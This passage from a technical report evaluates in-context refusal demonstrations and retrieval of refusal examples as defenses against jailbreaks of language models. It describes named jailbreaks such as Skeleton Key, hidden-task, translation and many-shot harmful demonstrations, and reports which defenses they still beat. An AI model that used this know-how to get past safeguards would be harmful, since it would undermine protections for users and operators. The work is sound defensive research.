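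### Deciding which answers are harmful

Every ASR depends on a rule for deciding which answers are harmful. The simplest is string matching, which searches each answer for phrases from a fixed list and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Wei and colleagues' list has 33 entries. "I'm sorry" is a fairly safe sign of refusal, but the list also contains "never", "illegal", "I must" and "As an", which can easily appear in a harmful answer ("As an example, ..."). String matching therefore misses some harmful answers. It also counts some harmless answers as successful attacks, because off-topic or nonsensical answers may contain none of the listed phrases.

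The program also miscounts responses that begin with a refusal and then comply. Xu and colleagues found that the model did this in 31 of 250 responses under their own defense, and string matching would count all 31 as refusals. This error is a particular risk with ICD, because the examples show the model how to open with the kind of refusal phrase the program looks for. If the model copies the opening and then answers the request, the measured ASR falls without any reduction in harm.

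Small details of wording can also make a refusal look like compliance. The default refusal in panda-guard begins "I’m sorry" with a curly apostrophe. If a tester's list of refusal phrases contains only the version with a straight apostrophe, a model that copies the example exactly may appear to have complied. Models trained to give partial, safe answers may be misjudged in the same way, since those answers may contain no refusal phrase.

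Most recent studies use a language model as the judge. Shen and colleagues compared a string-matching rule with three model judges and found that the rule gave higher ASRs across attacks, defenses and types of harm. Agreement between the rule and the model judges was between 0.071 and 0.126 on Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. For example, if a rule marks 30% of answers as harmful, a model judge marks 10%, and both mark the same 5%, they agree on 70% of answers. Chance alone would give 66%, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about 0.12.

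The model judges' ratings agreed only moderately. GPT-4o was stricter than Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.3, though all three had the same instructions. Their ratings differed most on subjects such as malware and economic harm, where it is hard to tell an explanation from actual help.

The cutoff matters as much as the judge. Both Shen and colleagues and Wang, Shi and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10 and, in their main tests, counted only a 10 as a successful attack, so a 9 counted as a success for the defense. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which tests a different defense, reports one strong attack with a median score of 10 before the defense and 8 after it. Under the strict cutoff, at least half of the defended answers would count as safe, even though an 8 is still high. Reporting the distribution of scores next to the ASR helps, and Xu and colleagues partly did this by giving an average harm score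 from 1 to 5. For the fiction attack on Vicuna, string matching showed no change under ICD, while the average harm score rose from 3.62 to 3.96.

A judge's mistakes also distort the measured size of an improvement. Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. If the true ASR is 5%, the measured ASR is 0.9 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.25%. If a defense then halves the true ASR to 2.5%, the measured ASR only falls to about 7.1%, a reduction of less than a quarter.

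A developer can correct for this by having people label a sample of answers and estimating the judge's two error rates from it:

true ASR = (reported ASR − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the example above, this gives (9.25 − 5)/(90 − 5), which is 5%. The sample should include answers from both the defended and the undefended model, because refusal examples change how the answers are worded, which may change the mistakes the judge makes.

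### How much a test set can show

Even with a perfect judge, a measured ASR has a margin of error, because the test requests are only a sample of what people might ask. For a rate p on n independent requests, the 95% margin is about ±1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). For an ASR of 10%, the margin is about ±2.6 points with 520 requests, ±5.9 with 100, as in PandaGuard, and ±8.3 with 50.

Comparing two rates takes more data than estimating one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the test (with and without the defense, for instance) needs roughly

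n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)) / (p₁−p₂)²

requests. The table applies this to several comparisons.

| Comparison | Requests needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 10% against 5% | about 430 |
| 3% against 1.5% | about 1,500 |
| 51% against 48% | about 4,400 |
| 10% against 9.5% | about 55,000 |

The third row shows results for Vicuna under the rewriting attack with one refusal demonstration and with two. A single run through AdvBench isn't enough to establish that the second demonstration helped. Three runs don't triple the sample size, because they reuse the same requests. The fall from 60% to 12% under the transferred suffix attack is large enough that a few dozen requests would have detected it.

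The second row is the likely situation for a developer with a strong model. If the model complies with 3% of attacks and ICD halves that, a test with 100 requests would typically find three successful attacks without the defense and one or two with it, a difference too small to show that the defense works. The results for the aware attacker also come from small samples. On Llama-2-13B, the fall from 36% to 22% is a change from 18 requests to 11 out of 50, which chance could easily produce. On Vicuna-13B, the fall from 92% to 88% is a change of two requests.

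Running the same requests with and without the defense makes a test much more sensitive, provided the analysis compares the results request by request. Suppose 52 of 520 requests succeed without ICD and 36 succeed with it. If the tester treats the two arms as unrelated samples, the drop from 10% to 6.9% isn't statistically significant. McNemar's test uses the same data but considers only the requests whose outcome changed. Suppose 22 requests succeeded only without ICD, 6 succeeded only with it, and 30 succeeded both times. If the defense had no effect, the 28 requests that changed should split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 22 to 6 would occur less than 1% of the time.

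These margins don't cover the choice of attacks. *AlcaTRAz* points out that some attacks barely work on an undefended model and others nearly always do, so an average over attacks depends on which attacks were tested as well as on how good the defense is. The nine ICD results in *SoK* average 20%, but without the two strongest attacks the average would be 10%. The strongest attack alone succeeds on 66% of the requests, so an attacker who can try all nine will succeed on at least that many. For a deployment decision, the worst result is often more informative than the average. Each attack's success rate should also appear next to its rate with no defense.

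Most tests count one answer per attack prompt, but an attacker can send the same prompt again. A 10% success rate on such a test could mean that every request has an independent 10% chance of success on each try, in which case about 65% of requests would succeed at least once in ten tries. It could also mean that the same tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case retrying wouldn't help. A tester can tell which case is closer by sending each prompt several times, at the product's randomness setting, and recording how many requests succeed at least once.

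## Choosing the examples: how many, on what subjects, fixed or retrieved

A developer using ICD has to choose how many refusals to show, how to word them, which requests they answer, and whether every user gets the same ones. Most studies of ICD don't vary these choices, so there is less evidence about them than about the method as a whole.

### How many refusals

By default, panda-guard uses one refusal demonstration. Wei and colleagues used one or two, Wang and colleagues used three, and Chen and colleagues used ten for ICD when comparing it with their own method.

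In Wei and colleagues' tests, the second refusal usually did less than the first. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the returns keep shrinking. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single refusal at the start of the input lowered the many-shot attack's success rate from 63.5% to 58.0%, and ten refusals lowered it only to 55.0%. Chen and colleagues ran this attack and one other on two lists of harmful requests, and in all four cases the single refusal produced 53% to 65% of the fall in log-odds that ten produced. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of number, because the single refusal came from earlier work on fine-tuning and its wording probably differs from that of the ten.

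*In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) tested different numbers of examples against fake pop-up windows, which attackers use to mislead models that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Each example pairs a screenshot of a pop-up with a response that lists the pop-up as a risk and then continues the task. The attack succeeded 58.3% of the time without examples, and 2.2%, 4.7% and 0.3% of the time with one, two and three examples. Yang and colleagues attribute the differences among the last three figures to randomness. These results may not carry over to ICD, because the agent is ignoring a distraction and doesn't refuse anything.

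It makes sense to start with one or two refusals and keep additional ones only if they lower the attack success rate on the developer's own tests by more than the margin of error.

### Plain requests or disguised ones

Wei and colleagues use examples in which the model refuses harmful requests written without a jailbreak, and they argue that the examples' subjects can be unrelated to the user's request. A developer who expects a particular jailbreak could instead show the model refusing requests that use it.

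*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* includes a small test of both kinds against Skeleton Key, an attack that tells the model it is in a research setting where the usual rules don't apply. With no defense, the attack succeeded on 53.4% of requests, averaged over Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Fixed refusals of plain requests lowered that to 40.6%. Fixed refusals of requests that a different jailbreak had hidden inside a routine task, such as completing a table, lowered it to 42.5%. With about 100 test prompts per model, chance could easily explain the gap between the two results. On Qwen, the plain refusals raised the success rate slightly, from 42.9% to 48.0%.

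So examples of refusing requests in one disguise gave no extra protection against requests in another. A likely reason is that the model can react to either the harmful goal or the disguise. A refusal of a plain request helps only if the model recognizes the same kind of goal in the disguised one. A refusal of a disguised request lets the model associate the disguise with refusing, which works even where the goal is hard to see. But if every example has the same disguise and a different subject, the disguise becomes the most reliable cue for refusing. The model can't use that cue to recognize an attack in another disguise, and it may find the cue in a harmless request. For example, a model that has just seen four refusals to fill in a table could refuse to fill in a customer's ordinary table.

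The pop-up experiments support the first half of this explanation. Examples that resembled the test pop-ups cut the attack's success rate from 58.3% to 0.3%. Examples with a different look or a different deception still cut it to 6.4%, perhaps because they were also pop-ups. To keep the agent from becoming oversensitive, Yang and colleagues also included harmless screenshots with normal responses, which ICD prompts lack.

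### Searching a store of refusals

A prompt can't hold a refusal for every known jailbreak, and most of those refusals would be irrelevant to any one request. Retrieval avoids both problems by storing many examples outside the prompt and inserting only the few that most resemble the user's message.

Before ICD, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023), in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, gave a chatbot up to ten examples of considerate replies to offensive remarks, taken from a store of 42,000 conversations. More examples made the chatbot's replies safer. Examples similar to the current conversation worked better than random ones on one dataset. On another, where the search could use only a single remark, examples found by keyword search weren't clearly better than random ones.

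Safety Context Retrieval (SCR) applies the idea to jailbreaks. Three of the four researchers behind it also worked on the original ICD paper. It has three steps:

1. The developer fills the store with plain harmful requests and their refusals. The SCR team used 50,000 pairs from WildJailbreak, a public dataset.
2. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer applies it to a batch of harmful requests. A safe model answers the plain versions, and the developer stores each disguised request with the matching refusal.
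3. When a user's message arrives, an embedding model converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that is close to the vectors of similar texts. The application finds the stored requests with the closest vectors, usually four, and adds them and their refusals to the prompt.

SCR pastes the refusal examples in as text, between two written instructions to answer safely. Its template mistakenly introduces the refusals as "examples of what you should not do".

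The search works well. The SCR team varied the store from 500 to 50,000 plain requests and checked whether the four retrieved examples belonged to the attack in use. For Skeleton Key and the hidden-task attack, accuracy approached 100% once the store held 8 to 16 examples of the attack. Accuracy was lower for a third attack, which translates the request into Marathi. The team attributes this to multilingual requests already in the store and argues that retrieving those is not an error.

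For the main tests, the team added 100 examples of each attack to the store and tested on 100 other prompts. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent by number of retrieved examples.

| Attack | Model | None | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton Key | Llama-3.1 | 52.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Skeleton Key | Qwen | 42.9 | 34.7 | 43.9 | 32.6 |
| Skeleton Key | Mistral | 65.3 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 18.4 |
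| Hidden task | Llama-3.1 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden task | Qwen | 61.0 | 19.0 | 15.0 | 21.0 |
| Hidden task | Mistral | 75.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Two examples reduce the average ASR from 55.9% to 18.5%, and two more reduce it to 16.2%. Confirming that second, smaller drop would take more than 4,000 prompts per arm, but these averages are based on about 600. The paper reports the four-example setting twice, and Qwen's ASR under the hidden-task attack is 21% in the first report and 15% in the second. That 6-point gap is larger than the 2.3-point average gain from doubling the examples. For the translation attack, the paper gives exact figures only for four examples, which reduced the ASR from 25%, 11% and 4% on the three models to zero.

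The next table compares SCR with a fixed ICD prompt, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Examples of it in the store | No defense | Fixed refusals | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | yes | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | yes | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Hidden task | yes | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| Transferred suffix | no | 34.9% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| 50 harmful demonstrations | no | 45.4% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
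| Rewriting | no | 33.3% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| Rewriting with branches | no | 29.8% | 17.9% | 10.1% |

SCR did better in every row of the table, but the search may not be the reason, because SCR also adds written instructions and may supply more examples than the fixed prompt. A run with the same instructions and four random examples from the same store would have isolated the effect of the search, but the team doesn't report one. The paper's claim that four examples bring the average ASR below 10% comes from a preliminary study. In the main results, the average over the first three attacks is 10.0%, and Skeleton Key still succeeds one time in five.

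### Attacks that the store doesn't cover

In the last four rows, SCR could retrieve only refusals of plain requests. It did best against the transferred suffix, where the search can find refusals on the same subject, and worst against rewriting, which hides the subject. But all four attacks were well known by 2025, so they are a poor test of how SCR would handle a new one.

The SCR team did not test SCR against Skeleton Key with the Skeleton Key examples removed from the store. The nearest evidence is the test with fixed refusals, in which the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. SCR might do somewhat better, since it can at least retrieve examples on the same subject as the request. The team acknowledges that SCR may struggle against highly novel attacks.

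The experiments also didn't include an attacker who knows about the example store. The prompts for Skeleton Key and the hidden-task attack came from an existing benchmark. An attacker who can query the system could look for wordings that retrieve unhelpful examples, and these results don't show how hard that would be.

### Harmless requests and running costs

The SCR team measured performance on harmless coding tasks, grade-school mathematics and exam questions. The average coding score rose from 64.4% to 68.0%, excluding Mistral, which could hardly do the coding tasks. The average fell from 70.3% to 69.1% in mathematics and stayed at 63.3% on the exam questions. Coding scores fell from 61.6% to 57.3% on Llama-3.1 but rose from 67.1% to 78.7% on Qwen. The team attributes the changes to random variation.

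None of these tests includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which SCR could be especially prone to refuse. If a customer asks how to reset a router password, SCR will retrieve the stored harmful request closest to that question, perhaps one about breaking into a router, and show the model a refusal of it. A fixed example would rarely be such a close match. A developer who uses SCR should test it on borderline harmless requests before relying on the scores above.

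Retrieval added considerable overhead in the paper's own measurements, although the paper describes it as negligible. The embedding model takes 29 GB of graphics memory, which nearly doubles the total from 30.3 to 59.5 GB. On the exam questions, running time rose from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds with four examples. The search accounted for 13.3 seconds of the increase, and longer prompts for most of the rest. A smaller embedding model might reduce memory use, but the team tested only one.

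### Bare refusals and refusals with reasons

No published test seems to have varied the wording of the refusals while keeping the requests the same, though the refusals in use differ a good deal. The one Wang and colleagues print explains that hacking an account is illegal and violates privacy. SCR's prompt for the hidden-task attack contains one refusal that gives a reason and another that reads only "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that." None of the three refusals offers the user a safe alternative.

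The closest evidence is again from computer agents. Yang and colleagues' example responses contain an analysis of risks and a plan for the next action. The pop-up attack succeeded 0.3% of the time when the analysis came first and 5.7% of the time when the plan came first. In one failure, the agent decided to click on the pop-up, then noted that the window was "atypical" and justified the click anyway. A language model writes its answer in order, so an analysis written after the decision can't change it.

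Most refusal examples use the weaker order, in which "I can't help with that" comes before the reason. A refusal that begins by naming the harmful goal might lead the model to look for that goal in a disguised request before it commits to an answer, but this is untested. A developer could test it with little effort by writing the same refusals with no reason, with the reason last and with the reason first, then running all three versions on the same attacks. The test should include harmless requests too, since looking for harmful goals could also lead the model to see harm in ordinary questions.

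### How a poor choice of examples shows up

Examples that are too close to the test set make the measured ASR lower than it will be in use. This problem affects SCR's main tests as well as Wei and colleagues' AdvBench tests. For Skeleton Key and the hidden-task attack, SCR's stored examples and test prompts came from the same benchmark, so they share a disguise even though the requests differ. A developer can check for this by sorting the test prompts by their similarity to the nearest example. If the ASR climbs steeply as similarity falls, the overall ASR mostly reflects performance on near-copies. Holding out whole disguises and whole subjects is safer than holding out individual prompts.

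Models may also copy the examples' wording. Meade and colleagues measured the variety of a model's replies with Self-BLEU, a word-overlap score that is higher when replies are less varied. The score rose from 5.6 with no examples to between 12 and 13.4 with ten. The rise was about the same for random examples as for similar ones, so retrieval wouldn't prevent it. A copied refusal can give the wrong reason, such as a warning about hacked accounts in reply to a request for a forged document. Counting the answers that share a long run of words with an example will reveal copying. The count should include answers to harmless requests, where any copied refusal is an error.

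A store can also become outdated, because SCR has no examples that match a new jailbreak's disguise until someone notices the attack and adds them. In the meantime, the retrieved examples may still match the subject, so the gap may not show up in similarity scores alone. A better check is to run newly published attacks against the system on a schedule and add examples whenever the ASR jumps. As with fixed examples, someone should read each new pair before adding it, because the search would retrieve a pair that accidentally shows compliance for users trying the same attack.

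## Refusal examples or a written safety instruction, alone and combined

A developer can also write a safety instruction telling the model to refuse harmful requests. This takes a sentence or two in the system message and doesn't require collecting or checking examples. Refusal demonstrations are therefore worth the effort only if they work better than an instruction or improve the defense when added to one.

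### Each defense alone

Wei and colleagues compared refusal examples with a written safety instruction in their 2023 tests of ICD. The instruction was the self-reminder, which tells the model to respond responsibly and comes from a 2023 paper on protecting ChatGPT. The table shows the average ASR under each defense. Wei and colleagues report the fall from 65% to 40% for the suffix search, and the other averages were calculated for this report from their rates for individual models. The averages cover four models for the transferred suffix and rewriting attacks and three for the adaptive searches.

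| Defense | Transferred suffix | Rewriting | Suffix search (adaptive) | Preamble search (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 37% | 65% | 67% |
| Self-reminder | 21% | 31% | 55% | 64% |
| One refusal | 9% | 22% | 48% | 56% |
| Two refusals | 6% | 16% | 40% | 44% |

Two refusal examples did better than the self-reminder in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and attack, and both defenses had an ASR of 0% in the other. One refusal example did better in 12. The gap was largest on Vicuna under the transferred suffix attack, where the self-reminder lowered the ASR from 60% to 39% and one refusal example lowered it to 12%. Wei and colleagues don't state whether the self-reminder, like the refusal examples, stayed in the input during the adaptive searches. If it didn't, the comparison favored the self-reminder.

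Three years later, *SoK* reported the opposite ranking. It tested both defenses on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 AdvBench requests for each of nine attacks.

| Attack | No defense | Refusal examples | Self-reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble search | 76% | 66% | 20% |
| Request hidden in program code | 62% | 46% | 18% |
| Layers of fiction | 42% | 16% | 8% |
| Rewriting with branches | 40% | 24% | 6% |
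| Request in cipher | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewriting | 22% | 20% | 6% |
| Hand-written tricks | 22% | 10% | 0% |
| Harmful demonstrations | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 34.0% | 20.2% | 6.4% |

Out of 450 jailbreak attempts, 153 succeeded with no defense, 91 with refusal examples and 29 with the self-reminder. The difference between the two defenses is far too large to be due to chance. However, the self-reminder also made Llama-3.1 refuse more harmless requests than the examples did.

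Differences in the attacks tested explain a little of the disagreement. In the 2023 tests, refusal examples had their clearest advantage against transferred suffixes. The suffix attack in *SoK* never succeeded on Llama-3.1 even without a defense, so it couldn't favor either method. But both studies tested the rewriting attack, with conflicting results. In 2023, two refusal examples lowered its average ASR from 37% to 16%, while the self-reminder lowered it only to 31%. On Llama-3.1, refusal examples lowered it from 22% to 20%, while the self-reminder lowered it to 6%.

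*SoK* also ran three attacks on a software agent built on Llama-3.1. The counts here assume 52 tasks, which fits the percentages it reports. An attack that evolves jailbreak prompts automatically succeeded on 13 tasks with no defense and on 10 with either defense. An attack that plants text in the agent's memory succeeded on 9 tasks with no defense, 7 with refusal examples and 3 with the self-reminder. An attack on the agent's planning succeeded on 6 tasks with no defense, 6 with the self-reminder and 8 with refusal examples. The differences between the two defenses are small, but none favors the examples. On plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, the two defenses performed equally well.

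### How well one reminder represents written instructions

The wording and placement of a "self-reminder" vary between papers. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), a paper on a different defense, describes it as a sentence before the user's request that asks for a responsible answer and a sentence after it that reminds the model not to generate harmful or misleading content. Wei and colleagues put their version only in the system message and don't print its wording.

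The position of the reminder could matter a good deal. A jailbreak can be several hundred words long. A reminder in the system message comes before all of it, while a reminder after the request is the last text the model processes before it answers. Chen and colleagues found that refusals work much better at the end of a long attack than at the start, and the same may be true of instructions. If *SoK* used the wrapped version, the position could account for part of its result. Llama-3.1 may also follow written instructions better than the models of 2023 did. Neither study separates these explanations.

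The wording of the system message also matters, and *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested it directly. The study combined 1,442 harmful requests with six jailbreak templates, ran the resulting prompts on 13 models, and used the safety classifier LlamaGuard-7B to judge the responses. For the system message, it tried a role prompt, which tells the model what it is, and a task prompt, which tells it what job to do.

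Averaged over the 13 models, Mou and colleagues' figures give an attack success rate (ASR) of 23.5% with no system message, 22.2% with the task prompt and 13.6% with the role prompt. On Mistral-7B, the task prompt lowered the ASR from 47.1% to 43.9%, and the role prompt lowered it to 26.4%. On four models, the ASR was higher with the task prompt than with no system message. Mou and colleagues suspect role prompts work because models learn during training to connect the phrase "AI assistant" with human values.

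The task prompt barely worked, while the role prompt prevented about two in five successful attacks. The conclusion about written instructions therefore depends on which prompt is tested.

More elaborate instructions can lower the ASR further. Intention analysis prompts the model to identify a request's purpose, then prompts it again with that analysis in context. In *SoK*, it lowered the average ASR to 4.2%. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* reports that prompting a model twice this way made it overcautious, with a high refusal rate.

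The 2023 comparison therefore shows only that two refusal examples outperformed one particular reminder in the system message on the models of that time. A developer who already has a good safety instruction can't conclude from it that examples would work better.

### Harmless examples and a role prompt

Most products already have a system message, so in practice it matters more whether adding examples to one helps. Mou and colleagues also tested this, combining the role prompt with three examples drawn at random from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The average ASR rose from 13.6% to 20.1%, which erased about two thirds of the role prompt's benefit. Ten of the 13 models became less safe, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 became slightly safer, and Claude 3 Haiku stayed at 0.01%. The largest rises were on Qwen1.5-14B, from 18.6% to 36.1%, and Qwen1.5-7B, from 21.2% to 38.1%.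 All 13 models were still at least slightly safer than with no system message.

From this, Mou and colleagues concluded that few-shot demonstrations may lead models to generate harmful responses. Later papers repeat the warning, but it doesn't apply directly to ICD because none of the study's examples contained a refusal. Relevant examples may have a different effect. In the same study, when models were given three hand-written examples of how to judge whether an answer was safe, the error rate on that task fell for 10 of the 13 models.

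### Refusals added to a role prompt and a task prompt

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues extended the comparison of role and task prompts to include refusal demonstrations. Their role and task prompts both ask for safe behavior and tell the model to refuse harmful requests.

Each of the two prompts was tested alone, with three harmless examples, and with three refusal examples. A seventh condition had no defense. The harmless examples were simple questions with correct answers, such as one about the capital of France.

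The attacks used six human-written templates. Three assign the model an amoral persona. The others require an agreeable opening, ban the usual wording of refusals, or disguise the request as poetry. Applying all six to AdvBench's 520 requests gave 3,120 test prompts. The judge was Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a model trained to classify responses as safe or unsafe. The templates were fixed in advance, so the results apply to attackers who copy known prompts and don't adapt them to the defense.

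The table shows the safe rate on AdvBench, which is 100% minus the ASR. Pangu is a model family from Huawei. The last row is Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, where it writes out its thinking before it answers.

| Model | No defense | Role prompt | Role + harmless | Role + refusals | Task prompt | Task + harmless | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
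| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 52.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

The contrast between the role prompt and the task prompt is sharpest for Qwen-7B. Adding three refusals to the role prompt raised its safe rate from 94.6% to 99.1%, but adding the same refusals to the task prompt lowered it from 96.5% to 82.9%. Qwen-7B and Llama-2 were both less safe with the task prompt and harmless examples than with no defense.

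In this table, most of the gain in safe rate comes from the instruction. Averaged over the five rows, the role prompt alone raises the safe rate from 75.5% to 94.9%, and the task prompt alone raises it to 91.1%. Adding any set of examples to either prompt raises its average by no more than 0.1 points.

Wang and colleagues measured the safe rate of eight models under attack with no defense, but their table of combined defenses covers only the five that were safest without one. It omits DeepSeek-7B (22% safe), Qwen2.5-7B (35%) and Pangu in reasoning mode (42%), which had the most to gain. The results may therefore not hold for less safe models, whose developers would most want to know whether the defenses work.

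### Whether the opposite effects hold up

Wang and colleagues claim that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. As evidence, they report average changes of +2.0 points with harmless examples and +2.2 with refusals for the role prompt, and −6.6 and −8.7 points for the task prompt. But the averages cover different models. The role-prompt averages leave out Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, which did badly with examples, but the task-prompt averages include it. The next table gives all four averages, recalculated from the AdvBench results, in percentage points.

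| Examples added | As published | All five models | Without the reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, to the role prompt | +2.0 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| Refusals, to the role prompt | +2.2 | −0.9 | +2.2 |
| Harmless, to the task prompt | −6.6 | −6.6 | −7.0 |
| Refusals, to the task prompt | −8.7 | −8.7 | −6.9 |

Across all five models, the role prompt no longer shows a gain. With the reasoning mode excluded, the gain from refusals matches the published figure, but the gain from harmless examples is 1.4 points. It reaches the published 2.0 only if Llama-2 is also excluded. The task prompt shows losses with or without these exclusions.

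The paper's own averages over its four datasets show the same pattern. For the role prompt, the change is −0.6 points with harmless examples and −0.9 with refusals, but the standard deviations, 3.1 and 5.4 points, are several times larger. For the task prompt, the changes are −3.0 and −4.0, with standard deviations of 7.6 and 5.4. One of the four datasets, XSTest, tests for over-refusal, so many of its requests are harmless and its safe rate is less informative.

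The paper reports that, without the reasoning mode, harmless examples improve the role prompt by an average of only 0.8 points across all four datasets. About three quarters of the total gain comes from Pangu, and the other three models gain about 0.2 points on average.

The odds of a successful attack are also a fair measure, and by that measure refusal examples help the role prompt more than the percentage-point averages above suggest. With the role prompt, most of these models already had safe rates of around 95%, so there was little room to improve, while one bad result could lower the average a lot. Adding refusal examples to the role prompt cut the odds about sixfold on Qwen-7B and more than fourfold on Pangu, but raised them nearly threefold on Qwen3-8B, both with and without reasoning. Averaged over the five models on a logarithmic scale, refusal examples cut the odds by about a third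 under the role prompt and more than doubled them under the task prompt.

There is some evidence that refusal examples affect the two prompts differently, but it is weaker than the paper suggests. The average benefit to the role prompt depends on which models are counted and how. The harm to the task prompt is better supported but not universal. On HarmBench, examples lowered the task prompt's safe rate by 14.2 points on Qwen-7B but raised it by 8.4 points on Qwen3-8B, although Wang and colleagues describe the degradation on HarmBench as consistent.

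Their explanation of the earlier warning is also wrong. They write that the harm Mou and colleagues found is specific to task prompts, while examples can help a role prompt, but Mou and colleagues found it with a role prompt. The two studies share some models and the same 1,442 requests. On Llama-2-7B, the earlier study found that harmless examples raised the ASR under a role prompt from 4.0% to 10.6%, while the later one found no change. The studies used different judges, examples and somewhat different attack templates, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Until the cause is known, developers shouldn't assume that examples are safe to add just because the system message describes a role.

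### Refusals compared with harmless examples

The AdvBench results include ten direct comparisons between refusal examples and harmless ones, such as a question about the capital of France, with one comparison for each model under each prompt. The harmless examples gave the higher safe rate in six of them. If refusal examples work by demonstrating how to refuse, they should make a model safer than harmless examples do.

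Refusals did better than harmless examples in all four comparisons on the 2023 models, Llama-2 and Qwen-7B. Harmless examples did better in all six comparisons on the 2025 models, Pangu and Qwen3-8B, the latter tested with and without reasoning. Five model configurations are too few to establish a trend, especially when two are the same model in different modes. But the best early results for ICD also came from 2023 models, so it is worth checking whether refusals still have an advantage over other examples on a current model.

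A harmless example may protect a model by showing the assistant behaving in its ordinary way, which would make the model less likely to take on the persona that a jailbreak assigns to it. The paper doesn't test this. The results fit poorly with the mixture model, under which ordinary answers to harmless questions should make little difference. Three harmless questions lowered Qwen-7B's safe rate by 21 points under the task prompt. The paper attributes this to examples drawing attention away from the instruction, but that doesn't explain why the same questions made Qwen3-8B safer.

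### Reasoning mode

Refusal demonstrations did worst on Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode. With the role prompt alone, its safe rate was 90.8%. Adding three refusal demonstrations lowered it to 77.6%, while adding harmless examples lowered it to 85.8%. With the task prompt, refusals lowered the safe rate from 77.4% to 61.5%. Every combination was still safer than the undefended model, which had a safe rate of 52.0%. A developer who compared only those two would not have noticed that the refusals made the prompt less safe.

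Wang and colleagues suggest that each step of reasoning is another point at which a jailbreak can lead the model to comply. That could explain why the reasoning mode is less safe in general, but not why refusal examples would make it worse. Another guess is that the examples show a refusal with no reasoning before it, so they don't show the model how to reason toward one. Yang and colleagues' finding that examples worked better with the analysis before the decision fits this guess but falls far short of proving it.

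The paper describes reasoning models as getting consistently worse with examples, but its evidence on combined defenses comes from one small model. This is a reason for caution because many current models reason before they answer, but we can't predict from it how a larger model would behave.

### The missing condition

Wang and colleagues never tested examples without an instruction, so their data can't show whether refusal examples could replace a role prompt or whether the two interact. The paper defines the interaction effect as the safe rate with the instruction and the examples minus the safe rate with the instruction alone, which measures the effect of adding examples to an instruction. Determining whether the instruction changes how well the examples work also requires knowing the effect of the examples alone.

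A developer can measure how the two defenses interact by running the same attack prompts under four conditions: no defense, the instruction alone, the refusals alone, and both. Suppose the attack success rates (ASRs) are 20%, 5%, 8% and 2%. With no defense, the odds of a successful attack are 0.25. The instruction alone cuts them by a factor of 4.75, and the refusals alone by about 2.9. If the two defenses worked independently, together they would cut the odds by a factor of about 13.7, giving an ASR of 1.8%. The measured 2% is very close, so in this case the defenses neither help nor hinder each other. If the ASR with both were 6% instead, adding the refusals would make the instruction less effective, and the developer would do better with the instruction alone, even though 6% is much better than 20%.

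Two further conditions are worth testing. The first replaces the refusals with harmless examples of the same length, to show whether the refusals matter or whether any examples would do. The second puts the instruction after the examples, next to the user's request, whereas Wang and colleagues always put it first. If they are right that examples distract the model from an instruction that comes before them, adding examples should weaken a task prompt less when the prompt comes last.

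## When attackers add examples of their own

Wei and colleagues proposed a defense and an attack, and tested them against each other on Vicuna-7B. The input contained the developer's refusal demonstrations, then the attacker's harmful demonstrations, then the harmful request. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench.

| Defense | 1 harmful demonstration | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
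| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| One refusal | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| Two refusals | 1% | 36% | 56% |

With no demonstrations of either kind, Vicuna complied with 1% of the requests. Two refusals therefore undid the effect of a single harmful demonstration, but attacks with ten harmful demonstrations still succeeded more than half the time. The second refusal made little difference in any column.

### How many harmful demonstrations a refusal cancels

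The log-odds of a successful attack allow the effects of harmful and refusal demonstrations to be compared. With no defense, the log-odds were −2.44 for one harmful demonstration, −0.20 for five and 1.90 for ten, so between five and ten each extra demonstration added about 0.42. With ten harmful demonstrations, adding two refusal demonstrations lowered the log-odds from 1.90 to 0.24. That drop of 1.66 offsets about four harmful demonstrations, or about three and a half using the average step between one and ten (0.48).

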